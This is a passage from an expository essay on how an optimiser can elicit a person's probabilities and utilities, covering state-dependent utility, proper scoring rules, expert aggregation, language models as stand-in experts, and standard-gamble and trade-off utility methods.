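The drawback is that nobody makes these choices. Baccelli points out that the full theorem also requires comparisons between lotteries that assign different odds to the same states. This amounts to asking whether a person would rather have one set of beliefs and one bet, or another set of beliefs and another bet. The person's hypothetical and actual preferences must also agree within each state. Even then, the method cannot recover the devastated husband's beliefs. It can only establish that his indifference comes from his utilities, and that he may well think failure possible.

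Jacques Drèze's 1961 approach uses the choices of people who can influence events. Reading 2 multiplies the probabilities in reading 1 by 1.6 and 0.4 and divides the utilities by the same factors. The new probabilities are valid because they still sum to 1. But suppose that reading 1 is true and the farmer can irrigate at no cost, which raises the chance of a good harvest to 0.7. The same factors now give 1.12 and 0.12, which can't be probabilities because they sum to more than 1. Baccelli proves that only one reading fits a person's choices if their different acts involve as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states. The proof assumes that influencing events costs the same however it is done, and that the value of money can depend on the state but not on the act.

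The same proof covers some people who cannot influence events, provided they do not maximise expected utility. For example, someone who judges every bet by the worst probabilities they consider plausible also uses different probabilities for different bets. The method can therefore reveal the beliefs of some people who depart from expected utility, but not those of a perfect expected-utility maximiser who only watches events. Assuming that people are rational does not necessarily make elicitation easier.

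Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, instead asks for bets on a second event that the person has no separate stake in. His example is a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs \$10,000 and pays \$100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she gives him a 90% chance of recovery. If it is worth twice as much when he is well enough to enjoy it with her, she gives him about 82%.

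To find out which, we enter him in a drug trial and tell her that he has a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. We then have her bet on which one he got, and cancel the bet unless he recovers. She wins or loses only in a world where he is well, so the value of money is constant. A second set of bets, cancelled unless he stays paralysed, works the same way. Suppose her bets show that she would put the chance that he got the drug at 60% if he recovers and 30% if he doesn't. Her overall probability of recovery $r$ must then satisfy

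$$0.6\,r + 0.3\,(1 - r) = 0.5,$$

so $r = 2/3$. By Bayes' rule, she gives him a chance of $0.4 \times (2/3) / 0.5$, or about 53%, if he got the placebo, and that is what she believed before there was a trial.

She must think that the drug affects recovery, and she must not care which treatment he had once she knows how he is. The second condition would fail for a drug with unpleasant side effects. Tsakas's method replaces one untestable assumption with another, but the elicitor can choose a proxy that makes the new assumption easy to defend. This seems the most practical of the three repairs when a suitable proxy exists.

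### Measuring expectations directly

The simplest extra data are the stated probabilities that Manski recommends collecting. If the farmer says 0.8 and 0.2, we divide the products by those numbers and get utilities of 0.625 and 2.5.

Manski's argument uses the ultimatum game and does not depend on state-dependent utility. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. After a rejection, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have interpreted this as a preference for fairness. Manski works out the best offer for six imaginary proposers, one for each combination of two utility functions (selfish and fair) and three beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six offer half, and two of those four are selfish. One of these selfish proposers believes that the chance of acceptance rises in proportion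 to the offer, from zero for nothing to certainty for the whole sum, so an even split maximises their expected earnings.

Manski finds it implausible to assume that people's expectations are correct, because a student estimating what a degree is worth faces the same problem as labour economists, who have far more data and still disagree. The assumption can also badly distort the preferences researchers infer. If students ignore their own ability when forecasting their earnings, a researcher who assumes they take it into account may conclude that they don't care about earnings.

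Asking people for their probabilities has weaknesses too, since it works only if they report the probabilities they act on. Paying them for accurate forecasts does not guarantee this, because such payments are themselves bets, so the political expert could still mislead us. The wording and scoring of the questions also matter a good deal, and elicitors have developed methods for both.

### When there are too few choices

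Even if we grant Savage's convention, a realistic number of choices may reveal little about beliefs and utilities separately. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, tested this on simulated people whose beliefs and utilities he knew. They chose among options with three possible results, using the logistic choice rule. The worst result had utility 0 and the best had utility 1, which left one utility to estimate. The model also estimated how each option's features shaped the person's beliefs about it, and how reliably the person chose the option with the higher expected utility.

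It recovered that reliability well, but the beliefs and utilities poorly. An option's expected utility might be 0.6 because the person gives the middle and best results a 40% chance each, and values the middle one at 0.5. It might also be 0.6 because they give those results chances of 60% and 20%, and value the middle one at about 0.67. Unlike the farmer's two readings, these lead to different predictions about other options, but the differences are small and hard to detect from a few dozen noisy choices.

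Helzner's extended model adds choices between lotteries with stated odds. The person's beliefs don't affect these choices, so unlimited data on enough varied lotteries would determine the utilities exactly. To test how much lotteries help in practice, he compared 50 choices under uncertainty with a mixture of 25 such choices and 25 lottery choices, across 100 simulated data sets. The mixture narrowed the range of plausible utilities by about 0.8% and did not measurably reduce the error in the estimates. He had not designed the lotteries to be informative about utilities, so better ones might help more, but adding a few gambles to a questionnaire will not necessarily solve the problem.

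Beliefs can be even harder to infer from choices. Helzner also applied the basic model to choices by two language models. The basic model described beliefs with at least 64 free parameters, but the 30 options provided only 29 independent differences in expected utility from which to infer them. More choices among the same options could therefore never determine the beliefs.

### When the person may also choose badly

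The readings so far assume that people choose what is best given their own beliefs and preferences, apart from some random error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They split a person's behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains any biases the person has. A planner $P$ produces policy $\pi$ from reward $R$, written $P(R) = \pi$. We learn only $\pi$ from behaviour, and many pairs of $P$ and $R$ produce it.

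Suppose someone orders tea every morning. They may like tea and choose well. They may like coffee and reliably choose the worse drink. Or they may have no preference and order out of habit. The second reading always exists, because we can define a planner $P'$ that does with any reward what $P$ would do with its opposite, so that $P'(-R) = P(R) = \pi$. One of the NeurIPS reviews of the paper (2018) picks out this case, in which the inferred reward is exactly the opposite of the true one. Watching the person in more cafés would not rule it out. (Inferring rewards from sequences of decisions involves further ambiguities, which arise even when the planner is known.)

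By the second part of the theorem, preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. Reversing two signs adds almost nothing to the length of a description, and the habit reading needs only a description of the behaviour. An accurate account of a person must include both their wants and their actual biases, so it may well be longer. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a reasonable preference for simplicity cannot distinguish the true pair from others that would lead an optimiser to do very badly by the person's real reward. They conclude that we need normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply.

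*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up by one of the theorem's authors, accepts that when rival theories in physics make identical predictions, we can use either. Preferences are different because an optimiser acts on them. Two readings of a person's choices can predict the same drink order but imply that the optimiser should bring different drinks.

People work out what others want all the time, often from very little evidence. This suggests that people mostly share the necessary assumptions, such as that someone who winces is not enjoying themselves. It does not contradict the theorem, which allows simple assumptions as long as they come from outside the behaviour. Asking people what they want also requires an assumption, because their answers are behaviour too, and we have to assume that they usually mean what they say.

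The theorem's extreme cases are therefore easy to dismiss in practice, since nobody believes that the tea drinker is trying to be miserable, but milder cases are harder. A thirty-year-old who saves very little may not care much about old age, may doubt that they will live that long, or may intend to save but never get round to it. Survey data can help with the second explanation. Koşar and O'Dea (2022), in *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models*, describe research which found that young people are too pessimistic about their survival and save less as a result. Choosing between the other two explanations still requires a view about what counts as a mistake.

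### Whose beliefs the optimiser should use

To predict what a person will do, an optimiser should use the person's own beliefs, including mistaken ones. In one study that Koşar and O'Dea review, a model using people's own survival expectations explained the response to a Dutch pension reform better than one using official life tables.

Accurate beliefs are usually better for deciding what would be good for the person, but the optimiser still needs the person's own beliefs to work out their utilities. Koşar and O'Dea describe a study of a US school district whose admissions system rewarded families for applying strategically. Many parents misjudged their children's chances of admission. The researchers surveyed parents about these chances and estimated that families would be better off under a system in which honest applications were the best strategy. A planner who assumed the parents' beliefs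 were accurate would have concluded that the change would make families worse off.

This error can make an optimiser's advice worse than no advice. Suppose bet B pays 12 instead of 8, so that the farmer prefers it to bet A (6 against 5). If reading 2 is true, the farmer is right to prefer B, which is worth 12 to them under accurate probabilities, while A is worth only 3.75. An optimiser that assumes reading 1 and applies the same forecast values A at 6 and B at 4.8, so it recommends A, the worse bet. When nobody has separated the farmer's beliefs from their utilities, it is safer to leave the products of probability and utility unchanged and accept the farmer's own ranking, even though the forecast then goes unused.

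The optimiser's beliefs may also be less accurate than the person's. A life table gives an average, and someone who expects to die early may have an illness that the optimiser doesn't know about. An elicitor should ask why the person disagrees with the forecast before overriding them.

It is often best to tell the person the forecast and let them choose again. A farmer who accepts probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 will choose the original bet A if reading 1 is true and the original bet B if reading 2 is true, so the second choice also shows which reading is right. A related method by Jay Lu, which Tsakas considers very promising, infers beliefs from how choices change when the analyst supplies information. It may need a lot of data because people's choices vary. It also requires them to believe the forecast, and a farmer who has seen a few bad ones might not.

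## Asking people for probabilities

An elicitor cannot separate people's beliefs from their utilities using their choices alone, and so usually has to ask them what they expect if both are needed. Statisticians have long done this with experts to estimate quantities for which there is little data. The same techniques work on a client's beliefs, but the aim is then to record what the client thinks, right or wrong.

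### From a few answers to a distribution

The elicitor first chooses quantities that the person has experience with and that will have a definite value, such as this year's yield from one field. Asking for a variance or a regression coefficient works less well, because few people think in those terms. The elicitor asks for a probability if the quantity is a yes-or-no event, and usually for quantiles if it is a number. The median is the value that the yield is equally likely to fall above or below, and the quartiles split each half into two equally likely ranges.

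Suppose a farmer gives a median of 6 tonnes per hectare and quartiles of 5 and 7. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 1.5 fits these answers, but so do many other curves. The elicitor therefore calculates a consequence of the normal curve that the farmer hasn't stated, and asks whether it sounds right. Under this curve, a yield below 3 has a chance of about 2%, or one year in fifty. If the farmer remembers such years coming about once a decade, they might lower the bottom quartile to about 4.4, or keep it and accept a curve with a longer lower tail. The elicitor then refits the curve and shows the farmer the new curve's consequences.

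Statisticians call the result an elicited prior, because they can update it with data. Suppose the farmer expects 70% of a new seed to germinate and is as confident as if they had seen seven out of ten seeds germinate. If four of the next ten germinate, the updated estimate is 11 out of 20, or 55%.

A prior can also do harm. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, give the condition for a simple regression with uncorrelated predictors. On average, using the prior beats ignoring it when

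$$n\,(\delta^2 - 2\tau^2) \le \sigma^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of observations, $\delta$ is how far the prior's centre is from the truth, $\tau$ is the prior's standard deviation and $\sigma$ is that of the noise in the data. Take $\sigma = 1$ and a centre that is off by 0.5. A person who claimed a standard deviation of 0.3 helps for up to 14 observations, and one who claimed 0.1 for only four. If they had claimed 0.4, their prior would have helped with any amount of data.

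### Scoring rules

If the answer will become known, the elicitor can pay people for accuracy. The oldest method is the Brier score, from 1950. A person reports a probability $q$, and their loss is $(1-q)^2$ if the event happens and $q^2$ if it doesn't. If they really believe $p$, they expect to lose

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so people minimize their expected loss by reporting what they believe. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. The incentive is weak, though. Someone who believes 0.7 expects a loss of 0.21 if they report 0.7 and 0.25 if they report 0.5. If the most they can lose is a dollar, hiding everything they know by reporting 0.5 costs them four cents on average.

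Some natural-looking rules are not proper. If we pay $q$ when the event happens and $1-q$ when it doesn't, a person who believes the probability is 0.7 expects 0.58 from an honest report and 0.70 from reporting 1.

Healy's *ExpEcon Methods* follows Savage in explaining proper scoring rules as menus of bets. For example, a person might choose between \$100 if it rains, \$100 if it stays dry, and \$75 for certain. If they care only about the average payment, they take the first bet when they think rain is more than 75% likely, the second when they think it is less than 25% likely, and the \$75 otherwise. If we add enough intermediate bets, each probability has its own best choice. But a risk-averse person takes the \$75 over a wider range of beliefs, so they look less sure than they are. Under the Brier score, they can remove all risk by reporting 0.5.

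The binarized scoring rule is meant to fix this by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. The chance is $1-(1-q)^2$ if the event happens and $1-q^2$ if it doesn't. The person can only win or lose, so the curvature of their utility for money no longer matters. Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui introduced the rule under this name in 2013 and found that it outperformed the quadratic (Brier) rule. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh confirmed their results in *Replication* (2020), a near-repeat of the study. The table shows the chances of winning under the rule for someone who believes an event is 80% likely.

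| Report | Chance of winning if it happens | Chance if it doesn't | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Honest reporting is still best, but reporting 0.7 is only one percentage point worse overall. It looks like a good hedge because it adds 15 points in the bad case and takes away 5 in the good one.

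### When payments distort the answers

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people resist that hedge. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one (for example, three in ten), and then asked for the chance that the urn was red. An honest student would repeat the number. Each student did this ten times, for a possible prize of \$8. All of them read that accurate reports would give them the best chance of winning, but the amount of detail they saw about the payments varied between groups of about 60.

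| What the students saw | False reports, all questions | False reports when the true chance wasn't 50% | Of those questions, answers moved towards 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for every report | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| A description of the payment method, without figures | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| No details | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

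Hiding the incentives roughly halved the rate of false reports and removed the pull towards the centre. Another group of students saw no figures in advance but learned after each round what their reports had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two. Risk aversion did not predict who misreported. Danz and colleagues also offered 162 people the pairs of winning chances without asking about beliefs. When the first chance in the pair had a 20% probability of counting, about half chose a pair more even than the best one.

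Moving answers towards the centre can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. Men put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than equally performing women did when the incentives were hidden. The gap fell to 4 points, and was not statistically significant, when the incentives were shown. Moving answers towards the centre would also distort the utilities in the farmer example. If a farmer who believes a good harvest is 80% likely reports 70%, we would infer that money is worth 2.3 times as much to them after a failed harvest as after a good one, instead of four times.

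Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias. This checks the analysis, but not whether other people would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a replication with new participants, but it ended with eight, too few to draw a conclusion.

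The most informative follow-up, Healy and Kagel's *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, reached a different result. Healy and Kagel collected answers from individuals and from pairs, and read the pairs' chat messages. When a jar held 12 red balls out of 20, 97% of individuals under the binarized rule correctly reported 60%, against 92% of those who saw no incentives. Only 8 of the 61 pairs under the binarized rule ever reported something other than a belief they had stated in the chat. Even under the improper rule that rewards claims of certainty, about 90% of individuals gave the correct answer for the jar. Healy and Kagel conclude that people are more often confused than strategic, and that many dislike lying.

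Healy and Kagel ask readers not to call this a failed replication, because much differed between the two experiments. Their participants typed a number, whereas the Pittsburgh students clicked on a slider, and the slider may have made answers less exact. The screens also illustrated the question differently. It seems likely that people report honestly by default and that a prominent display of payments can distract or tempt them. The two teams give similar practical advice. Healy and Kagel would explain the payments in the instructions, keep them off the answer screen, and tell people that honesty maximises their expected earnings, which closely resembles the third row of the table.

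Healy and Kagel also recommend replacing the scoring rule with a price list. Each row offers a choice between "\$8 if the event happens" and "\$8 with probability $k$%", with $k$ rising from 1 to 100, and one row chosen at random determines the payment. If a person switches from the first option to the second at 70, their belief is about 0.7. A false report gives them the worse option in some rows, so they can see that honest answers are best for them without combining two sets of probabilities. Holt (2026) also favours choice menus over further repairs to the quadratic rule. In low-stakes work, asking without payment may be enough. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a comparison by Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon in which elaborate incentives did not always produce better data than unpaid questions.

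### Combining several experts

An optimiser that lacks a reliable forecast may need a single forecast from several experts who disagree. The experts can either discuss the question until they agree on a probability distribution, or answer separately and let a formula combine their answers.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan developed, relies on discussion:

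1. A facilitator defines the quantity precisely, gives every expert the same summary of the evidence, and has them practise on an unrelated question.
2. Each expert privately writes down a plausible range, then a median, then quartiles or similar points. The range comes first so that a central guess does not anchor it.
3. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows all the curves together.
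4. The experts explain their differences, especially where one of them knows something the others don't.
5. The group agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.
6. The facilitator fits a final curve, reads out some of its consequences, and adjusts it if the group objects.

Because step 5 uses an imaginary observer, nobody has to give up their own opinion. But the method depends on a facilitator who can stop a confident speaker from dominating.

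Roger Cooke's classical model uses a formula and weights the experts by their performance. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for the quantities of interest and also for some calibration questions, which are questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. If an expert's percentiles are right, 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest one, 45% in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above the highest. The accuracy score is the p-value of a test of this hypothesis, meaning roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. With $N$ questions and a share $s_i$ of the answers in interval $i$, the test statistic is

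$$2N\sum_i s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}, \qquad p = (0.05,\ 0.45,\ 0.45,\ 0.05),$$

which the analyst compares with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose Ana and Ben each answer 20 questions. The correct answers fall in Ana's four intervals 2, 8, 8 and 2 times, and in Ben's 5, 5, 6 and 4 times. Ana's accuracy score is then about 0.62, and Ben's is about 0.0009.

The information score rewards narrow ranges. It is the average over the questions of $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/r_i)$, where $r_i$ is the fraction of the whole plausible range that interval $i$ covers. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, the analyst measures the range on a logarithmic scale. An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy times information. If Ben's information score is 2 and Ana's is 1, Ana still gets more than 99% of the weight, because accuracy scores vary much more than information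 scores. The analyst also gives zero weight to anyone whose accuracy falls below a cut-off, and picks the cut-off that makes the combined forecast score best on the calibration questions. The final distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

Because the same questions are used to set the weights and score the result, a fair test needs questions that weren't used to set the weights. Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke ran such a test in 2017 on 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. When they used the same questions for both steps, performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 32 of the studies. They then set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions and scored the result on the rest. The accuracy of the performance-weighted forecasts fell to about 75% of the equally weighted forecasts' accuracy, but they were about twice as informative. Performance weights had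 the higher product of the two scores in 26 of the 33 studies.

That is an advantage if one accepts the product as the measure of success. Someone who mainly wants to avoid ranges that miss the truth has a reason to prefer equal weights. Robert Clemen had earlier found no significant out-of-sample advantage over equal weights in 14 studies, using a test that left out one question at a time. Cooke objected that this test favours equal weights, because removing a question shifts weight towards the experts who had answered it badly.

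Another objection is that good calibration questions are scarce, and performance on them may not predict performance on the question that matters. The weights are also sensitive to luck. If two more answers had fallen outside Ana's ranges, one at each end, her accuracy score would have dropped from 0.62 to 0.10. Equal weighting seems the sensible default unless there are many closely related calibration questions.

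### Dependence and causes

Probabilities for individual events do not make a complete model. If a concert organiser gives a storm a 30% chance and a power cut a 20% chance, the chance of both could be anything from 0 to 20%. It would be 6% if the events were independent, but storms cause power cuts, so the elicitor has to ask a conditional question, such as how likely a power cut would be in a storm. Specifying every joint probability for ten yes-or-no events takes 1,023 numbers, too many for anyone to supply. The usual solution is to draw a diagram of which events directly influence which. If no event has more than two direct causes, 40 conditional probabilities are enough, provided that the diagram is right.

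An optimiser also needs the probability of an outcome if it acts, which may not match how often that outcome accompanies the action. Suppose a farmer irrigates only in dry years. Harvests are good in 60% of those years and in 80% of the wet, unirrigated ones, so irrigation looks harmful. But if only 30% of dry years would have had good harvests without irrigation, it doubles the chance of a good harvest in a dry year. The model needs the answer to "If we irrigate this field in a dry year, how likely is it to do well?", which can differ from the answer to "How often do irrigated fields do well?"

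Even experts can read a conditional question in more than one way. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) compared human experts' and language models' estimates of the risk of ransomware attacks. They traced a systematic gap between the two to one question, which was ambiguous about what to assume. When they clarified the wording and asked the language models again, the estimates became consistent.

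### Language models as stand-in experts

In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of each other's reasons and revise. A study with three rounds usually takes three or four months. Lorenz and Fritz sought a faster version by giving language models different expert personas and running the same procedure with them. They tested this by asking single-round panels of five to estimate how often an AI agent succeeded at cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. For the two leading models they tried, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. The correlation largely vanished when they hid the names of the agents and benchmarks. The panels also agreed with human experts on most quantities in three earlier studies. But the panellists' plausible ranges contained the truth only 39 to 80% of the time, depending on the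 benchmark.

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) found worse calibration when they asked models for explicit 95% intervals. They put 400 questions about health, personality and jobs to eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44% of the time. Larger models did better, but extra reasoning effort did not consistently help.

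Hobor and colleagues largely corrected the interval widths with conformal prediction. They took 30% of the questions, divided each error by the width of the stated interval, and chose a multiplier at least as large as about 95% of the resulting ratios. They then used it to adjust the intervals for the remaining questions. With a multiplier of 2, for example, an interval from 20 to 30 around an estimate of 25 becomes 5 to 45, extending twice the original width on each side of the estimate. This brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. Like Cooke's method, conformal prediction needs questions with known answers. It doesn't change the central estimates.

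Answers from a panel of language models are also less independent than they appear. Zou and Liu asked Claude Opus 4.7 and a smaller Gemini model for priors on regression coefficients. The models' errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rephrased questions and the two companies' models. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one, and combining them as if they came from 20 independent experts would place very high confidence in a shared mistake. Much of that mistake arose because the models gave each feature's effect on its own instead of its effect with the other features held fixed. Across 18 further datasets, centring the prior on a model's answers improved predictions on six and worsened them on four. It is safer to let the data determine how much weight such a prior gets.

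These results support using language models for the optimiser's own forecast, with corrected ranges, but not as a substitute for asking the client. Lorenz and Fritz, and Hobor and colleagues, scored the answers mainly against facts about the world, whereas a client's belief may be mistaken or rest on something only they know. A language model told to answer as a sixty-year-old wheat farmer can at best describe what such farmers tend to think. If this farmer thinks otherwise, using the model's figure would distort the utilities we infer, even if that figure were more accurate.

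## Asking people for utilities

Unlike a forecast, a stated utility can't be checked against later events, so elicitors ask about utilities in more than one way and compare the answers. The quickest way is to have people rate each outcome from 0 (the worst) to 100 (the best). However, *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) points out that these ratings have no necessary connection to the numbers an expected utility calculation needs. For example, someone may rate an outcome at 50 and still prefer it to an even chance of the best or the worst. The main alternatives all involve finding the point at which a person considers two options equally good.

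### Standard gambles and certainty equivalents

In a standard gamble, a person chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, as in the question used to place Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff. Suppose a patient has a limp, and an operation would either cure it or leave them unable to walk. They would accept the operation at a 90% chance of success but not at 60%. The elicitor tries probabilities in between until the patient can't choose. If that happens at 80%, the limp has a utility of 0.8 on a scale from 0 (unable to walk) to 1 (cured).

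The certainty equivalent method keeps the gamble fixed and varies the certain outcome until the person finds the two equally good. On a scale where getting nothing has utility 0 and getting 100 has utility 1, if someone finds 40 for certain as good as an even chance of 100 or nothing, then 40 has utility 0.5. The amount they find as good as an even chance of 40 or nothing has utility 0.25, and the amount they find as good as an even chance of 100 or 40 has utility 0.75. This method needs outcomes that come in amounts, such as money or years, while the standard gamble also works for outcomes that don't, such as having a limp.

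Both methods assume that people give a 50% chance a weight of 0.5. According to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to medium and large ones. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a 50% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.42. Someone who values every unit of money equally would price the even chance of 100 at about 42. We would record 42 as having a utility of 0.5 and wrongly conclude that extra money matters less to them as they get more of it.

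### The trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe's method avoids this problem by comparing two gambles that depend on the same event. In their experiment, people imagined that they had one of two diseases and had to choose an operation before finding out which.

| | Disease 1 | Disease 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Common operation | 5 years of life | 6 years |
| New operation | 2 years of life | $x_1$ years |

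Participants stated the $x_1$ that made the operations equally good. The 6 in the table then became their own $x_1$, and they stated a new figure, $x_2$, for the new operation. If a person gives disease 2 the weight $s$, whatever that is, the first answer implies

$$s\,[u(x_1) - u(6)] = (1-s)\,[u(5) - u(2)],$$

and the second implies

$$s\,[u(x_2) - u(x_1)] = (1-s)\,[u(5) - u(2)].$$

The right-hand sides are the same, so $u(x_2) - u(x_1) = u(x_1) - u(6)$, and $s$ drops out. Two more rounds give lifespans equally spaced in utility. The average answers were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years, so if 6 years has utility 0 and 31.5 has utility 1, the three in between have utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

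The argument only requires $s$ to stay the same from one question to the next, so $s$ doesn't have to be a probability. Under prospect theory, it stays the same as long as disease 1 always brings the shorter life. Nobody has to know the odds either, and the participants had only a vague idea of how likely each disease was. The method would also work on the farmer from earlier, but only within each kind of harvest. It could show how quickly extra money loses value after a failed harvest, but not how much more a unit of money is worth then than after a good harvest.

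The questions are harder than standard gambles, and a mistake in one answer carries over into the next. Wakker and Deneffe left out nine of the 54 participants, who gave inconsistent or incomplete answers or could not answer at all. They left out another four because no lifespan was long enough to make the last pair of operations equal.

### When two methods disagree

Twenty of the participants also answered standard gambles about the lifespans they had given. Each gamble was between 6 years and the longest lifespan the participant had given.

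| Lifespan (average) | Utility from the trade-off method | Utility from the standard gamble (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 years | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 17.0 years | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 23.1 years | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The gap is large enough to change which treatment is chosen. Suppose one treatment gives a certain 11.3 years and another gives an even chance of 6 or 31.5 years. The risky treatment has an expected utility of 0.5, so an optimiser using the standard gamble figures would pick the safe treatment, while one using the trade-off figures would pick the risky one.

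Standard gambles and certainty equivalents also give inconsistent utilities. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, used a person's answer to one kind of question to set up the other, so that a consistent person would arrive back at the original number. In all four experiments, many people arrived at a different number. Probability weighting alone can't explain this, because both questions involve the same probability. Their explanation is that people in a standard gamble treat the certain outcome as something they already have, so the gamble offers a possible gain and a possible loss, and people who dislike losses ask for better odds.

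*Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005) compared five methods on 65 economics students, in sessions at least a week apart. The table shows the results for 24 years in a state of moderate pain and anxiety, with some trouble walking and dressing. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1, a utility of 0.68 means that a year in this state is worth 68% of a healthy one. The last two columns are rough calculations from the median answers, and treat every year of life as equally valuable.

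| Question | Median answer | Utility if people weight probabilities correctly | Utility with prospect theory's corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 years ill for certain, or what chance of 24 healthy years? | 68% | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| A 68% chance of 24 healthy years, or how many years ill for certain? | 27 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 24 years ill for certain, or a 68% chance of how many healthy years? | 28 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
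| A 35% chance of 24 years ill, or what chance of 24 healthy years? | 17% | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| A 35% chance of 24 years ill, or a 35% chance of how many healthy years? | 11 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

(In the second and third questions, each student's own answer to the first replaced the 68%.)

The three questions with a guaranteed option give higher utilities than the two without one. People seem to value certainty in itself, which is why *Lottery Equivalents* (McCord and de Neufville, 1986) had proposed comparing gambles only with other gambles.

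The corrections in the last column allow for both probability weighting and loss aversion. For a standard gamble with answer $p$, the corrected utility is

$$\frac{w^+(p)}{w^+(p) + \lambda\, w^-(1-p)},$$

where $w^+$ and $w^-$ are the weights people give to chances of gains and losses, and $\lambda$ is how much more a loss matters than an equal gain. Take the patient who answered 80%. With the 1992 estimates, the weights are 0.61 and 0.26 and $\lambda$ is 2.25, so the utility of the limp falls from 0.8 to 0.51.

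*Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) found that such corrections removed the gap between standard gambles and certainty equivalents. In the 2005 experiment, the corrections brought three of the five methods together but overcorrected the other two. Fitting the corrections to the students' own answers worked better. Seven to nine of the ten possible pairs of methods differed significantly for this health state before any correction, and three or four still did afterwards.

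Correcting an answer also assumes that the person made a mistake. Someone who knows the odds and still wants to give certainty extra weight would get advice that ignores this wish. If the elicitor can go back to the person, it is better to show them the conflict and let them settle it, as Wakker and Deneffe recommend. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker suggest using corrected utilities when that is impossible.

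For outcomes that come in amounts, the trade-off method is the best choice if the person has the patience for it, and certainty equivalents are a quicker substitute. For other outcomes, comparing two gambles seems safer than using a standard gamble. A single standard gamble is still useful as a check if the elicitor remembers which way it tends to err.

### Outcomes with several attributes

Most outcomes differ in several ways at once. A flat has a rent, a commute and a floor area, and with ten levels of each there are a thousand possible flats, too many to ask about one by one. The solution, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, is to measure a utility for each attribute separately and then combine them. How to combine them depends on which of these conditions the person's preferences meet:

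- Preferential independence: how much of one attribute the person would give up for another does not depend on the levels of the rest.
- Utility independence: the person's choices between gambles on one attribute do not depend on the fixed levels of the others.
- Additive independence: only the odds for each attribute on its own matter, and not which levels occur together.

To test the last condition, we can offer someone two gambles on flats. The first is an even chance of a large flat with a short commute or a small flat with a long one. The second is an even chance of a large flat with a long commute or a small flat with a short one. Both gambles give the same odds of a large flat and of a short commute, so additive independence requires the person to find them equally good. Someone who mainly wants to avoid a small flat with a long commute would prefer the second.

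If additive independence holds, utility is a weighted sum of the separate utilities, with weights that add up to 1. If each of two attributes is only utility independent of the other, there is an extra product term:

$$u = k_1 u_1 + k_2 u_2 + (1 - k_1 - k_2)\,u_1 u_2.$$

Here $k_1$ is the utility of an outcome that is best on the first attribute and worst on the second. We can measure this utility with any of the methods above. If $k_1$ and $k_2$ are both 0.6, the product term is negative, and the two gambles on flats have expected utilities of 0.5 and 0.6. If $k_1$ and $k_2$ add up to 1, the product term is zero, which leaves a weighted sum.

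For three or more attributes, the corresponding formula is

$$1 + K u = \prod_i (1 + K k_i u_i),$$

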